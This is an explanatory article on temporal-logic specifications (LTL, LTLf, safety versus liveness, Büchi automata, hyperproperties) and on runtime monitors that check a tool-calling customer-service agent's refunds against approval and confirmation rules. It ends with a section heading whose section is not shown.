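# Temporal safety and liveness specifications for multi-step AI agents

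## Agent traces and the temporal logic used to describe them

A temporal specification formally states what must hold over the whole sequence of steps that a system takes. Computer scientists divide these specifications into safety properties, such as "the agent pays no refund before approval", and liveness properties, such as "the agent eventually confirms every refund". They usually write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli wanted to prove properties of computer programs, especially programs that run side by side and share data. Reinforcement learning researchers later used LTL to constrain and train agents. More recently, several groups have applied it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), which act on the world by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function.

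### A requirement that no single step can break

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with four tools. Authenticate establishes who the customer is, approve obtains permission for a refund, refund pays out the money, and confirm sends the customer a confirmation. Compare two sessions:

- authenticate, approve, refund, confirm
- authenticate, refund, approve, confirm

The two sessions contain the same four calls with the same arguments. A filter that checks each call in isolation has to treat the refund the same way in both sessions, so it either blocks a legitimate refund or allows an unapproved one. The filter needs a record of what came before the refund to tell the sessions apart.

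Written policies for real agents contain rules of this kind. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, where the agent must confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before starting any task. In one test case, a user named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. An agent running under DynaGuard, a guardrail model that compares an agent's output with written policies, looked up the order and disclosed its details without authenticating the user. Looking up an order is routine for such an agent, and was wrong here only because the identity check had not come first.

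*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents four constructed violations in which every individual call also occurs in some compliant session. Three concern the order of calls, an earlier event that rules out a later one, and the number of calls. In the fourth, the agent sends a message after reading untrusted content. A guard without memory misses all four by construction, but the examples do not show how often real agents commit such violations.

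### Traces, propositions and properties

A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the ordered record of an agent's steps. A customer session produces a finite trace, while a service that never shuts down is idealised as producing an infinite one. A prefix is the part of a trace seen so far, so "authenticate, approve" is a prefix of the compliant session above. A property is the set of traces that meet some requirement, and a specification is one or more properties written in a formal language.

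Pnueli's traces were sequences of program states, each following from the previous one by a transition relation. He had operating systems in mind, which normally run without halting and produce no final output to judge. Traces of LLM agents usually record tool calls because, as Xiao and colleagues put it, an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it issues.

Researchers differ on what counts as one step. Xiao and colleagues give each agent action one position in the trace and record the tool's result at that same position. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) record the call and its return as separate events. "The next step" after a refund is therefore the agent's next action in the first system, but normally the refund's own result in the second. A formula copied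 between the two systems can change meaning unnoticed. For the shop's agent, one step is one agent action.

A tool call carries names, numbers and free text, which propositional logic cannot handle directly. The link is the atomic proposition, a yes-or-no test on one step. Grounding means computing the truth value of each such test from the actual step. Take a call that refunds 50 dollars on some order:

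| Proposition | Test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate | the step is a successful authentication | false |
| approve | the step is a request for approval that came back granted | false |
| refund | the step is a refund | true |
| small | the step is a refund of 42 dollars or less | false |
| confirm | the step is a confirmation to the customer | false |

The step becomes {refund}, the set of propositions that are true of it. A 30-dollar refund would become {refund, small}. These sets omit the order number and the wording of any message, and no formula over these five propositions can distinguish two steps with the same truth values.

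Whether a rule works as intended therefore depends heavily on how carefully its tests are written. If approve were true whenever the agent requested approval, the rule would allow a refund even after the request was refused. Kamath and colleagues guard against a similar mistake in their rule for order lookups, which requires that the earlier customer search found a user and that this user owns the order. Tests can also use running totals. Xiao and colleagues keep counters outside the logic, such as the number of transfers so far, and give the logic only the result of a comparison such as "at most two".

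In reinforcement learning, the standard model of how traces arise is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Most versions add a numerical reward for each step. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history. In the shop, a state might record whether the customer is authenticated and whether a refund awaits confirmation, and the payment system might reject a refund call with probability 0.05. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, the MDP determines a probability distribution over traces, so one can ask how likely a trace is to have a given property.

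### The operators of linear temporal logic

Pnueli added two operators to ordinary logic, F for "eventually" and G for "always", and he counted the present as part of the future. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, presented temporal logic as a general tool for reasoning about sequences of states. The version in common use today builds its formulas from this grammar, where p is any atomic proposition:

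φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is a proposition, the negation of a formula, X (next) applied to a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or U (until). The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are defined from negation and "and" in the usual way. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does. Weak until, φ W ψ, abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

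A formula has a truth value at every step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula when the formula is true at step 1. Here is a session of six steps:

1. authenticate
2. approve
3. refund of 30 dollars
4. confirm
5. refund of 40 dollars
6. confirm

LTL in its original form deals with infinite traces, so let the agent stand idle forever afterwards, with all five propositions false.

| Formula | True at step i when | On the six-step session |
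|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at step i + 1 | X approve is true at step 1 and false everywhere else |
| F φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F approve is true at steps 1 and 2, false from step 3 on |
| G φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬refund is false at steps 1 to 5, true from step 6 on |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to j − 1 | ¬refund U approve is true at steps 1 and 2, false from step 3 on |
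| φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at step i and at every later step | ¬refund W approve is true at steps 1 and 2, false at steps 3 to 5, true from step 6 on |

U and W give different results at step 6. Neither a refund nor an approval occurs from that step on, so W holds, but U fails because φ U ψ requires ψ to occur eventually. The English word "until" can have either meaning. Someone who writes "no refund until approval" usually doesn't mean that an approval must eventually occur.

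Operators can also be nested. Pnueli used G(p → F q) to say that whenever p is true, q will eventually follow. His example was an operating system that grants every request it receives.

### Five requirements for the shop's agent

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent pays no refund until approval | ¬refund W approve |
| B | Every refund is at most 42 dollars | G(refund → small) |
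| C | The agent eventually confirms every refund | G(refund → F confirm) |
| D | The agent confirms every refund within three actions | G(refund → (X confirm ∨ XX confirm ∨ XXX confirm)) |
| E | The agent pays no refund until approval, and approval must come | ¬refund U approve |

The 42-dollar limit comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose worked example combines B and E. Suppose approval has occurred and the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund. The call is a refund that fails the amount test, so the proposed step violates the combined requirement before any money moves. Elsewhere they write "refund only after a policy check" as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, which is A's pattern with W written in terms of U and G.

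The six-step session satisfies all five. If the agent swaps steps 2 and 3, only A and E fail. If it raises the later refund to 50 dollars, only B fails. Without the final confirmation, C and D fail. A customer who authenticates, asks a question and leaves produces a trace that satisfies A to D but violates E, because no approval is ever given. A is therefore the sensible rule for most shops, while E suits a session meant to get a refund approved.

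The formulas also allow more than they may appear to. A holds in the six-step session even though a single approval covers both refunds. B caps each refund but not their total, so the session can pay out 70 dollars. One confirmation after two refunds would satisfy C. A shop that wants a new approval for each refund could add G(refund → X(¬refund W approve)). The six-step session violates this rule because the agent pays the 40 dollars at step 5 with no new approval after step 3.

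### Traces that end

Customer sessions end, and there are two common ways to fit the logic to finite traces. One, used above, is to pad the trace. Fu and colleagues add a final state that loops back to itself forever, so that an existing LTL checker can process the run. In the loop, every test on a tool event is false, while tests on the environment are evaluated against its final condition.

Padding a finite trace with idle steps can change whether a formula holds. In a session made up entirely of refunds, F ¬refund ("some step is not a refund") is false, but it becomes true once idle steps follow. To prevent this, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, add a marker proposition that is true on the real steps and false afterwards. In their translation, any future step that X or U points to must be a marked one.

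The other way is to define the logic on finite traces from the start. In that 2013 paper, De Giacomo and Vardi gave the name LTLf to a variant that researchers in planning and business-process modelling were already using, and worked out how much it can express. In work on LLM agents, Xiao and colleagues cite the 2013 paper for their logic, and *AgentLTL* (2026) builds its specification language on DECLARE, a 2007 business-process framework that describes processes by constraints on finite traces. LTLf has the same grammar as LTL, but F now means "at some step up to the last", and G means "at every step up to the last".

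X needs a decision, because the last step has no successor. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, define two versions:

- Strong next, X φ, is true at step i when step i is not the last and φ is true at step i + 1.
- Weak next, here Xw φ, is true at step i when either step i is the last or φ is true at step i + 1. It is equivalent to ¬X¬φ.

So at the last step of a finite trace, strong next is false and weak next is true, whatever φ is. They agree at every other step, and therefore at every step of an infinite trace, which is why LTL needs only one next operator.

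Requirement D shows why the choice between strong and weak next matters. Suppose a session runs authenticate, approve, refund, and then ends. D fails under strong next because the session contains no confirmation, but it holds under weak next because the session ended before the three actions were up. D uses strong next, which a shop that cares about its customers would want. The rule about fresh approval needs weak next on finite traces, so its X has to be Xw. Under strong next, any session that ended in a refund would violate the rule, even if every refund was properly approved.

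Some formulas change meaning completely on finite traces. On an infinite trace, GF confirm means that confirmations recur forever, and FG confirm means that from some point on every step is a confirmation. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean that the last step is a confirmation. Requirement C does not reduce to this because it has an implication between its G and its F. On a finite trace it still means that a confirmation follows every refund before the session ends.

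### Automata for finite and infinite traces

Programs that check formulas mostly use automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the propositions true at the current step. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

The automaton for requirement A needs three states: waiting, approved and broken. It starts in waiting. An approval moves it to approved, a refund moves it to broken, and any other step leaves it where it is. It never leaves approved or broken. Waiting and approved are accepting states. The automaton for E has the same states and moves, but only approved is accepting, which is the only difference between W and U on a finite trace.

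Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts precisely the traces satisfying the formula. A DFA has exactly one next state for each current state and input. De Giacomo and Vardi first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if any of its runs does. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula, and making it deterministic can increase the size exponentially again. The shop's requirements are nowhere near that worst case, since B and C need two states each, A and E three, and D five. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state DFA can check that a trace has an even number of steps, which no LTLf formula can express.

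An infinite trace has no final state to check, so a Büchi automaton, which has the same parts as a finite automaton, accepts the trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for C has two states, clear and owing. It starts in clear, which is the accepting state, moves to owing on a refund, and returns to clear on a confirmation. As a finite automaton, it accepts the sessions that end with no unconfirmed refund. As a Büchi automaton, it accepts the infinite traces on which it always returns to clear after a refund. If an agent pays one refund and then idles forever, the automaton stays in owing and rejects the trace.

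Every LTL formula can be translated into an equivalent Büchi automaton. Büchi automata recognise the omega-regular properties, some of which LTL cannot express. Some formulas, such as FG confirm, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, so making their automata deterministic requires a more complicated acceptance condition. In their synthesis paper, De Giacomo and Vardi identify the lack of good algorithms for this step as the main practical obstacle to computing an agent's strategy directly from an LTL formula. For finite traces, a standard textbook construction makes the automaton deterministic.

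## Dividing requirements into safety and liveness

Requirement A is a safety property, which rules something out. An unapproved refund moves its automaton to broken, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make the trace satisfy A. Requirement C is a liveness property, which requires something to happen. Its automaton rejects an infinite trace only if the automaton enters owing and never leaves, so after any finite number of steps, the trace could still satisfy C if a confirmation follows.

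The terms "safety" and "liveness" date from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He described a safety property as one "which states that something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which states that something must happen. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. He proved that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Two processes that did nothing would also satisfy this property, so safety alone rarely describes a useful program.

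*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes how Lamport arrived at the two classes. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove partial correctness and termination for sequential programs. Partial correctness means that a program started on correct input can stop only with correct output, and termination means that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of both properties. He took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems. His 1977 definitions were informal. He defined safety rigorously in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later.

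### The exact definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set P of infinite traces. The symbols σ and β stand for infinite traces, α for a finite trace, and i for a natural number. The notation σᵢ means the first i steps of σ, and αβ means α followed by β.

- P is a safety property when ∀σ (σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β σᵢβ ∉ P).
- P is a liveness property when ∀α ∃β αβ ∈ P.

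Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend into a trace satisfying the property. For a liveness property, every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so no such prefix exists.

The "bad thing" that a safety property rules out happens at an identifiable step, but the "good thing" that a liveness property requires can be spread over the whole trace. In GF confirm, for example, no single confirmation is enough.

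Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be looser than theirs. If a property fails their definition, then some finite execution α has no continuation that satisfies the property. That makes α a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is at least partly about safety.

A stricter definition would swap the quantifiers and require a single β that completes every α. Requirement C meets this definition, because a confirmation followed by idling completes any prefix. Alpern and Schneider rejected the stricter version because it excludes properties that look like liveness. One such property for the shop is "if the session opens with authentication, then from some point on every step is a confirmation, and otherwise from some point on no step is". Every prefix can be completed, but the β that completes it depends on the first step.

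Lamport's definition of safety differs slightly from Alpern and Schneider's. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025), a finite prefix satisfies a property if the infinite trace that repeats the prefix's last state forever satisfies it. A property is a safety property if a trace satisfies it exactly when all the trace's non-empty prefixes do. Lamport restricts this definition to properties whose truth doesn't change when a state is repeated. The restriction suits program states but not logs of actions, where repeating a refund step means paying a second refund. The shop's rule about fresh approval, G(refund → X(¬refund W approve)), therefore falls outside Lamport's definition. It is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a second refund without a new approval permanently violates it.

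### The decomposition theorem

Many requirements, including E, are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but there is also a short elementary proof.

The division uses the closure cl(P), which contains every trace whose prefixes each have some continuation in P. No prefix of such a trace rules out P, although the full trace may still fail to satisfy P. Let L = P ∪ ¬cl(P), where ¬cl(P) is the set of traces outside the closure.

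1. P is contained in cl(P). If σ is in P, the rest of σ continues each of its prefixes to a trace in P.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside cl(P), some prefix σᵢ has no continuation in P. Every trace σᵢβ starts with this prefix, so every one of them is outside cl(P) too.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is also in L. If it has none, then every trace that starts with α is outside cl(P), and so in L.
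4. The intersection is P. By distributing the intersection over the union, cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)). The first part equals P by step 1, and the second is empty.

The closure is also the smallest safety property that contains P. Suppose a safety property S contains P, and σ is outside S. Then σ has a prefix with no continuation in S, hence none in P, so σ is outside cl(P). So P is a safety property exactly when cl(P) = P, and a liveness property exactly when cl(P) contains all traces. Only the property that every trace satisfies belongs to both classes.

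*A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) uses the closure to classify some small formulas. "The first step is a, and some step is not a" has the closure "the first step is a", so it is neither safety nor liveness. GF a and FG ¬a are both liveness properties, even though each is the negation of the other.

The theorem is weaker evidence for the usefulness of the division than it first appears. In the same paper, Alpern and Schneider show that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as at least two different steps, a and b, exist. Let Lₐ contain the traces that end in a repeated forever, and L_b those that end in b repeated forever. P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b are liveness properties, because any prefix can continue with endless a or endless b. No trace is in both Lₐ and L_b, so the intersection of the two properties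 is P. Even the cap on refunds in requirement B splits this way, into "B holds or the agent ends up idle forever" and "B holds or the agent ends up confirming forever", though nobody would want to check these two instead of B. The better argument for the division is that safety and liveness properties need different methods of proof.

### Closed and dense sets

Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with the topological view of the two classes, in which safety properties are the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are the dense sets. Two traces are close in this topology when they agree on a long prefix. A set approximates a trace σ if, for every n, some member of the set agrees with σ on the first n steps. A set is closed if it contains every trace it approximates, and dense if it approximates every trace.

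F approve is not closed. It contains the trace with an approval at step 1, the trace with an approval at step 2 after one idle step, and so on. These traces agree with the trace of endless idling on longer and longer prefixes, but endless idling contains no approval, so it is not in F approve. F approve is dense, because we can keep the first n steps of any trace and insert an approval after them.

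Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain the topology through an observer who sees one step at a time. A property is open if, whenever it holds, the observer can confirm it after finitely many steps. A property is closed if its complement is open, so the observer can detect every violation after finitely many steps. F approve is open because a single approval is enough to confirm it. C is neither open nor closed. After any prefix, the agent might still pay another refund and never confirm it, or it might still confirm the last one, so no prefix proves or refutes C.

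### Splitting requirement E

Requirement E, ¬refund U approve, is equivalent to

(¬refund W approve) ∧ F approve.

The first conjunct is requirement A, a safety property, and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider split "until" in the same way. Other researchers had classed it as pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider rejected that because "until" also rules out a bad thing that no later step can undo, here a refund before approval.

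The construction in the theorem yields the same first conjunct. A prefix has a continuation in E exactly when it contains no refund before the first approval, so cl(E) = A. The second conjunct comes out differently. L contains the traces that satisfy E together with those that violate A. In the former, an approval comes before any refund, and in the latter, a refund comes before any approval. Put together, they are simply the traces that contain an approval or a refund, so

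L = F(approve ∨ refund).

L is weaker than F approve. The session "authenticate, refund", followed by idling, satisfies L without containing an approval. This difference is harmless as long as both parts apply, since the session violates A. L is always the weakest possible second part. If M is any property with cl(P) ∩ M = P, then each trace in M is either in P or outside cl(P), so it is in L.

The difference matters if someone uses the two parts separately. A shop that scored its agent on L alone would count an unapproved refund as a success. F approve expresses what the shop wants and is easier to read.

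### What the division means for automata and proofs

Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986; journal version 1987) expresses the two classes in terms of deterministic Büchi automata. Some transitions in these automata may be undefined, and an automaton rejects a trace as soon as the trace requires one. An undefined transition represents the bad thing, and a visit to an accepting state represents the good thing.

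A safety recogniser is an automaton in which every cycle contains an accepting state, so it rejects a trace only when it has no transition for the next step. A liveness recogniser has a transition for every possible step and a path from every state to an accepting one. Alpern and Schneider proved that these automata correspond to the safety and liveness properties that deterministic Büchi automata can specify.

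Their version of the decomposition works directly on the automaton. For E, it starts with the three states from before, with approved as the only accepting state.

- To get the safety part, delete every state from which the automaton can no longer accept, and make all remaining states accepting. Only broken disappears. A refund in waiting now has no transition, and the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy A.
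- To get the liveness part, delete the same states but leave the accepting states as they are. Then add a new accepting state that loops to itself on every step, and send every missing transition there. A refund in waiting now leads to acceptance, so the automaton accepts exactly the traces with an approval or a refund.

The result is the same pair as the set construction produced, A and F(approve ∨ refund). Manolios and Trefler also cover properties that have no deterministic Büchi automaton, such as FG confirm. They compute the closure of any Büchi automaton with the same deletion step, then take the union of the original property and the closure's complement as the liveness part. Büchi automata can express unions and complements, so both parts of an omega-regular property are also omega-regular.

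The automata also explain why the two classes need different proofs. Proving a safety property means showing that the program never triggers an undefined transition. Suppose the shop's program keeps a variable ok, which starts as false, becomes true only when an approval comes back granted, and must be true before any refund goes out. We need to prove that ok is false whenever the automaton for A is in waiting. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it, because the approval that sets ok to true also moves the automaton to approved. The program therefore cannot issue a refund while the automaton is in waiting. A claim that holds at the start and is preserved by every step is called an invariant, and a safety proof needs only invariants. Using a variable to record past events, as ok does, is a general technique. Lamport, for example, expresses "x must equal 1 before it can equal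 2" by adding a Boolean variable that records whether x has been 1.

To prove a liveness property, one must show that the program cannot stay forever in a group of non-accepting states, such as owing in the automaton for C. An invariant alone cannot establish this, because a program that stays in owing and does nothing preserves every invariant. The proof also needs a well-founded measure, which is a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as a natural number. Suppose every refund puts a confirmation task at the back of a queue, and the program completes one task per step. The number of tasks ahead of the confirmation falls at each step, so the confirmation must eventually happen. An invariant is still needed to guarantee that the queue contains a confirmation whenever the automaton is in owing. If new tasks could be added ahead of the confirmation, the measure could rise, and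 a steady supply of such tasks could postpone the confirmation forever.

Liveness proofs also depend more on assumptions about the system's environment. Lamport noted in 1977 that they must exclude executions in which the same process runs every time, but safety proofs need not. In the shop, checking ok before each refund protects A no matter which component chooses the agent's actions, but the argument for C works only if something keeps processing the queue.

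### Deadlines and endings

The five requirements fall into place as follows.

| | Class on infinite traces | Prefix that makes a violation final | Violation that only appears if the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safety | a refund with no earlier approval | none |
| B | safety | a refund above 42 dollars | none |
| C | liveness | none | a refund is still unconfirmed |
| D | safety | a refund and three further steps without a confirmation | the session ends within three steps of a refund, with no confirmation after it |
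| E | neither | a refund with no earlier approval | no approval has come |

C and D both require confirmations, but D is a safety property because it sets a deadline of three actions. Once three actions have passed without a confirmation, no later action can undo the violation. The same holds for any fixed number of actions. The online note *Defining Safety and Liveness* gives "if x=0 then x=1 three steps later" as an example of a safety property whose violation shows only over several states.

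D implies C, but C is weaker than D with an unspecified deadline. An agent could confirm its first refund after one step, its second after two, and so on. It would satisfy C, but for any fixed deadline, some of its confirmations would be late.

Endings have a similar effect to deadlines. Suppose every session ends, and the log records the end as a step after which nothing else can happen. A session that ends with an unconfirmed refund then permanently violates C at that step. Every property is therefore a safety property for such sessions, because no continuation can undo a violation once the end is recorded.

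A shop that checks C at the end of each session still assumes that every session ends. That assumption is a liveness property, as Lamport observes of halting in general, because any finite behaviour could be followed by a halt. The shop could turn it into a safety property too by closing every session after, say, 50 actions.

### What a requirement without a deadline rules out

By definition, a liveness property excludes no finite behaviour. An agent that paid a refund a million steps ago and has sent no confirmation since has not violated C. Monitors and learning algorithms have access only to finite prefixes, so neither can observe a violation of a liveness property.

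Lamport argues that liveness properties are useless in theory, because people do not live forever, but useful in practice. It is hard to prove that a program stops within a given time. Proving that it eventually stops is easier, and rules out programs that would miss every deadline because they never stop. The proof also shows what the program has to do before it can finish, which helps people judge whether it will finish in time. Checking liveness also catches mistakes in the specification, since a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

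The last point needs some care in the shop example. An agent that idles forever violates only E. It satisfies C, along with A, B and D, because it never pays a refund that would need confirming. The argument about proofs helps only where someone can write a proof. When nobody can predict an agent's choices well enough to prove anything about them, a deadline like the one in D is usually the more useful requirement.

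Liveness requirements can also rule out finite behaviour when combined with other rules. Suppose the shop adds a safety rule that the agent sends at most one confirmation per session. After "authenticate, approve, refund, confirm, refund", the agent has broken neither this rule nor C. But C now requires another confirmation, which the new rule forbids, so no continuation satisfies both. The second refund was the mistake, although no single requirement forbids it. In terms of the theorem, the closure of a conjunction can be stricter than the conjunction of the closures.

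### Requirements on many traces at once

The theorem covers every set of traces, but some requirements do not describe a set of traces. Suppose the shop keeps a confidential fraud score for each customer, and the agent's replies must not reveal it. A reply such as "your approval will take two days" reveals something about the score if customers with a low score get a different reply to the same messages. Detecting this requires comparing sessions, because the reply looks harmless in a single transcript.

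Security researchers call this kind of requirement non-interference. Its original form requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. Clarkson and Schneider point out that whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce, so non-interference is not a property of individual traces. They introduced the term hyperproperty for a set of sets of traces. A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, and satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H.

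If a system satisfies a trace property, it still does after losing some of its possible traces. Trace properties therefore cannot express a requirement that can fail when traces are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. This system meets the requirement that its possible outputs be the same whatever the secret is. Without the traces in which it chooses a fixed 0 or 1, it always outputs the secret and no longer meets that requirement.

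LTL describes one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, present HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over several traces. Let sameReply be true at a step when the agent gives the same reply in both sessions π and π′, and let sameInput be true when the customer sends the same messages in both. The rule about fraud scores could then read

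∀π ∀π′ (sameReply W ¬sameInput).

The replies must agree as long as the customer's messages agree. Two finite sessions are enough to prove a violation, so this is a 2-safety hyperproperty. A k-safety hyperproperty is one whose violations always show up in at most k finite traces. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies such a requirement exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. Invariants can therefore be used to prove these requirements too, though on the larger system made up of the k copies.

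The formula is too strict for an agent that varies its wording at random, because such an agent violates it without revealing anything. A looser condition, generalised non-interference, allows randomness. It requires that for any two possible traces there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite set of observations can refute this, because the missing trace might still appear later. Clarkson and Schneider class it as hyperliveness and show that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys later logics and the algorithms for checking them, and adds knowledge and robustness to the requirements that involve comparing executions.

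Averages and probabilities cause the same difficulty. "The mean response time over all sessions is below one second" is not a trace property, because a slow session is acceptable if enough others are fast. "The mean response time in each session is below one second" is a trace property, because each session passes or fails by itself. "The agent confirms every refund with probability at least 0.99" describes the distribution over traces that a policy and an MDP produce together, so a single session with a missing confirmation neither proves nor disproves it.

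Probabilities can even reverse the order of difficulty between C and D. Suppose each attempt to send a confirmation fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and the agent retries until one succeeds before doing anything else. Every attempt could fail, so the agent does not satisfy C on all traces. But the chance of n failures in a row is 0.05ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so C holds with probability 1. The agent misses the deadline in D when the first three attempts fail, which happens for one refund in 8,000. If the agent pays refunds forever, it will eventually miss the deadline with probability 1, so D holds with probability 0.

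## Runtime monitors and what they can decide from an unfinished trace

A runtime monitor reads a trace step by step, and after each step it reports whether the trace satisfies a specification, violates it or could still do either. A shop can therefore learn of an unapproved refund when it happens, rather than from its logs at the end of the day, after the money has gone. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) compares this with model checking, which examines every execution a system could produce and needs a complete model of the system. A monitor examines a single execution and needs no model, so it also works on a system whose internals nobody can describe. But it gives no information about sessions that did not take place.

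LTL describes infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a prefix. Bauer and colleagues therefore give each prefix one of three verdicts:

- true, if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, in all other cases

They argue that a monitor limited to the verdicts "true" and "false" would be misleading. After "authenticate", the next step could be an approval, which satisfies requirement E, or a refund, which violates it, but the monitor would have to report "true" or "false" before that step occurs.

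### Compiling the formula into an automaton

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor for a formula φ in four stages.

1. They translate φ and its negation ¬φ into two Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, they test whether each state can still accept some infinite trace. States that can become the accepting states of a finite automaton. The first finite automaton then accepts the prefixes that can still lead to a trace satisfying φ, and the second accepts those that can still lead to a violation.
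3. They make both automata deterministic and run them side by side. The verdict is false when the first rejects the prefix, true when the second rejects it, and inconclusive when both accept.
4. They merge equivalent states, which gives the smallest deterministic monitor for φ.

For requirement A, the resulting monitor has the same three states as before. Its verdict is inconclusive in waiting, true in approved and false in broken. The monitor reports true or false at the earliest possible step, because the verdict depends only on which continuations exist.

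As with the automata for LTLf, stages 1 and 3 can each increase the size exponentially, and for some formulas no deterministic monitor avoids the double increase. Practical formulas seem to cause much less growth. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 LTL formulas from Dwyer and colleagues' collection of specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor was a single state that always outputs "inconclusive". For the other 54, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and each monitor had fewer states than its two Büchi automata combined.

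A compiled monitor stores only its current state, and each step takes one lookup in a transition table, so the work per step doesn't grow as the trace gets longer. The table can be large. If it has a separate entry for every combination of truth values, 5 propositions need 32 entries per state and 20 need about a million. Bauer and colleagues' implementation skips stage 3 to avoid the second exponential increase. It tracks every state the nondeterministic automata could be in, which takes more work per step but less preparation.

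### Rewriting the formula after each step

In the other method, called progression, the monitor replaces the formula after each step with a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. This requires no automaton. Let P(φ, s) be the formula that replaces φ after step s.

| Formula | What remains after step s |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is true at s, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬P(φ, s) |
| φ ∧ ψ | P(φ, s) ∧ P(ψ, s) |
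| X φ | φ |
| F φ | P(φ, s) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | P(φ, s) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | P(ψ, s) ∨ (P(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The rule for W has the same form as the rule for U. The method is correct because, as *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011) states, step s followed by an infinite trace w satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies P(φ, s). If the remaining formula simplifies to true or false, the monitor reports that value as its verdict.

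Requirement D turns into a countdown. A refund leaves

(confirm ∨ X confirm ∨ XX confirm) ∧ D.

After one step without a confirmation, the bracket shortens to confirm ∨ X confirm. After a second, it shortens to confirm. A third makes the bracket false, which makes the whole formula false. Requirement C sets no deadline for the confirmation. A refund changes its formula to F confirm ∧ C, which stays the same at every later step until a confirmation changes it back to C.

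The amount of computation at each step now depends on the length of the remaining formula, which may grow with the number of steps. If the agent pays a second refund before confirming the first, the rules produce F confirm ∧ F confirm ∧ C, and a monitor that never removes duplicates adds another copy with every such refund. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) compares the two methods on an extension of LTL with quantifiers over data, using five random traces of 100 steps for each formula. In some cases the rewritten formula kept growing, although the additions didn't change its meaning. The automaton-based monitor stayed about the same size.

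For plain LTL, simplification solves this problem. Every rewritten formula is a Boolean combination of parts of the original, so only finitely many differ in meaning. A monitor that keeps them in a standard form may need space exponential in the length of the original formula, but that space does not depend on the length of the trace. If the monitor also stores the result of each rewriting for reuse, it gradually builds an automaton. Some such care is necessary. Roşu and Havelund found in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* (2005) that directly executing the definition of LTL on finite traces was quite inefficient.

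Progression is still useful when the rules change during a run. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) notes that rewriting has a higher overhead than an automaton but lets users change the formula at run time. A supervisor who lowers the refund limit during a session can add a conjunct to the remaining formula.

### Why progression may report a violation late

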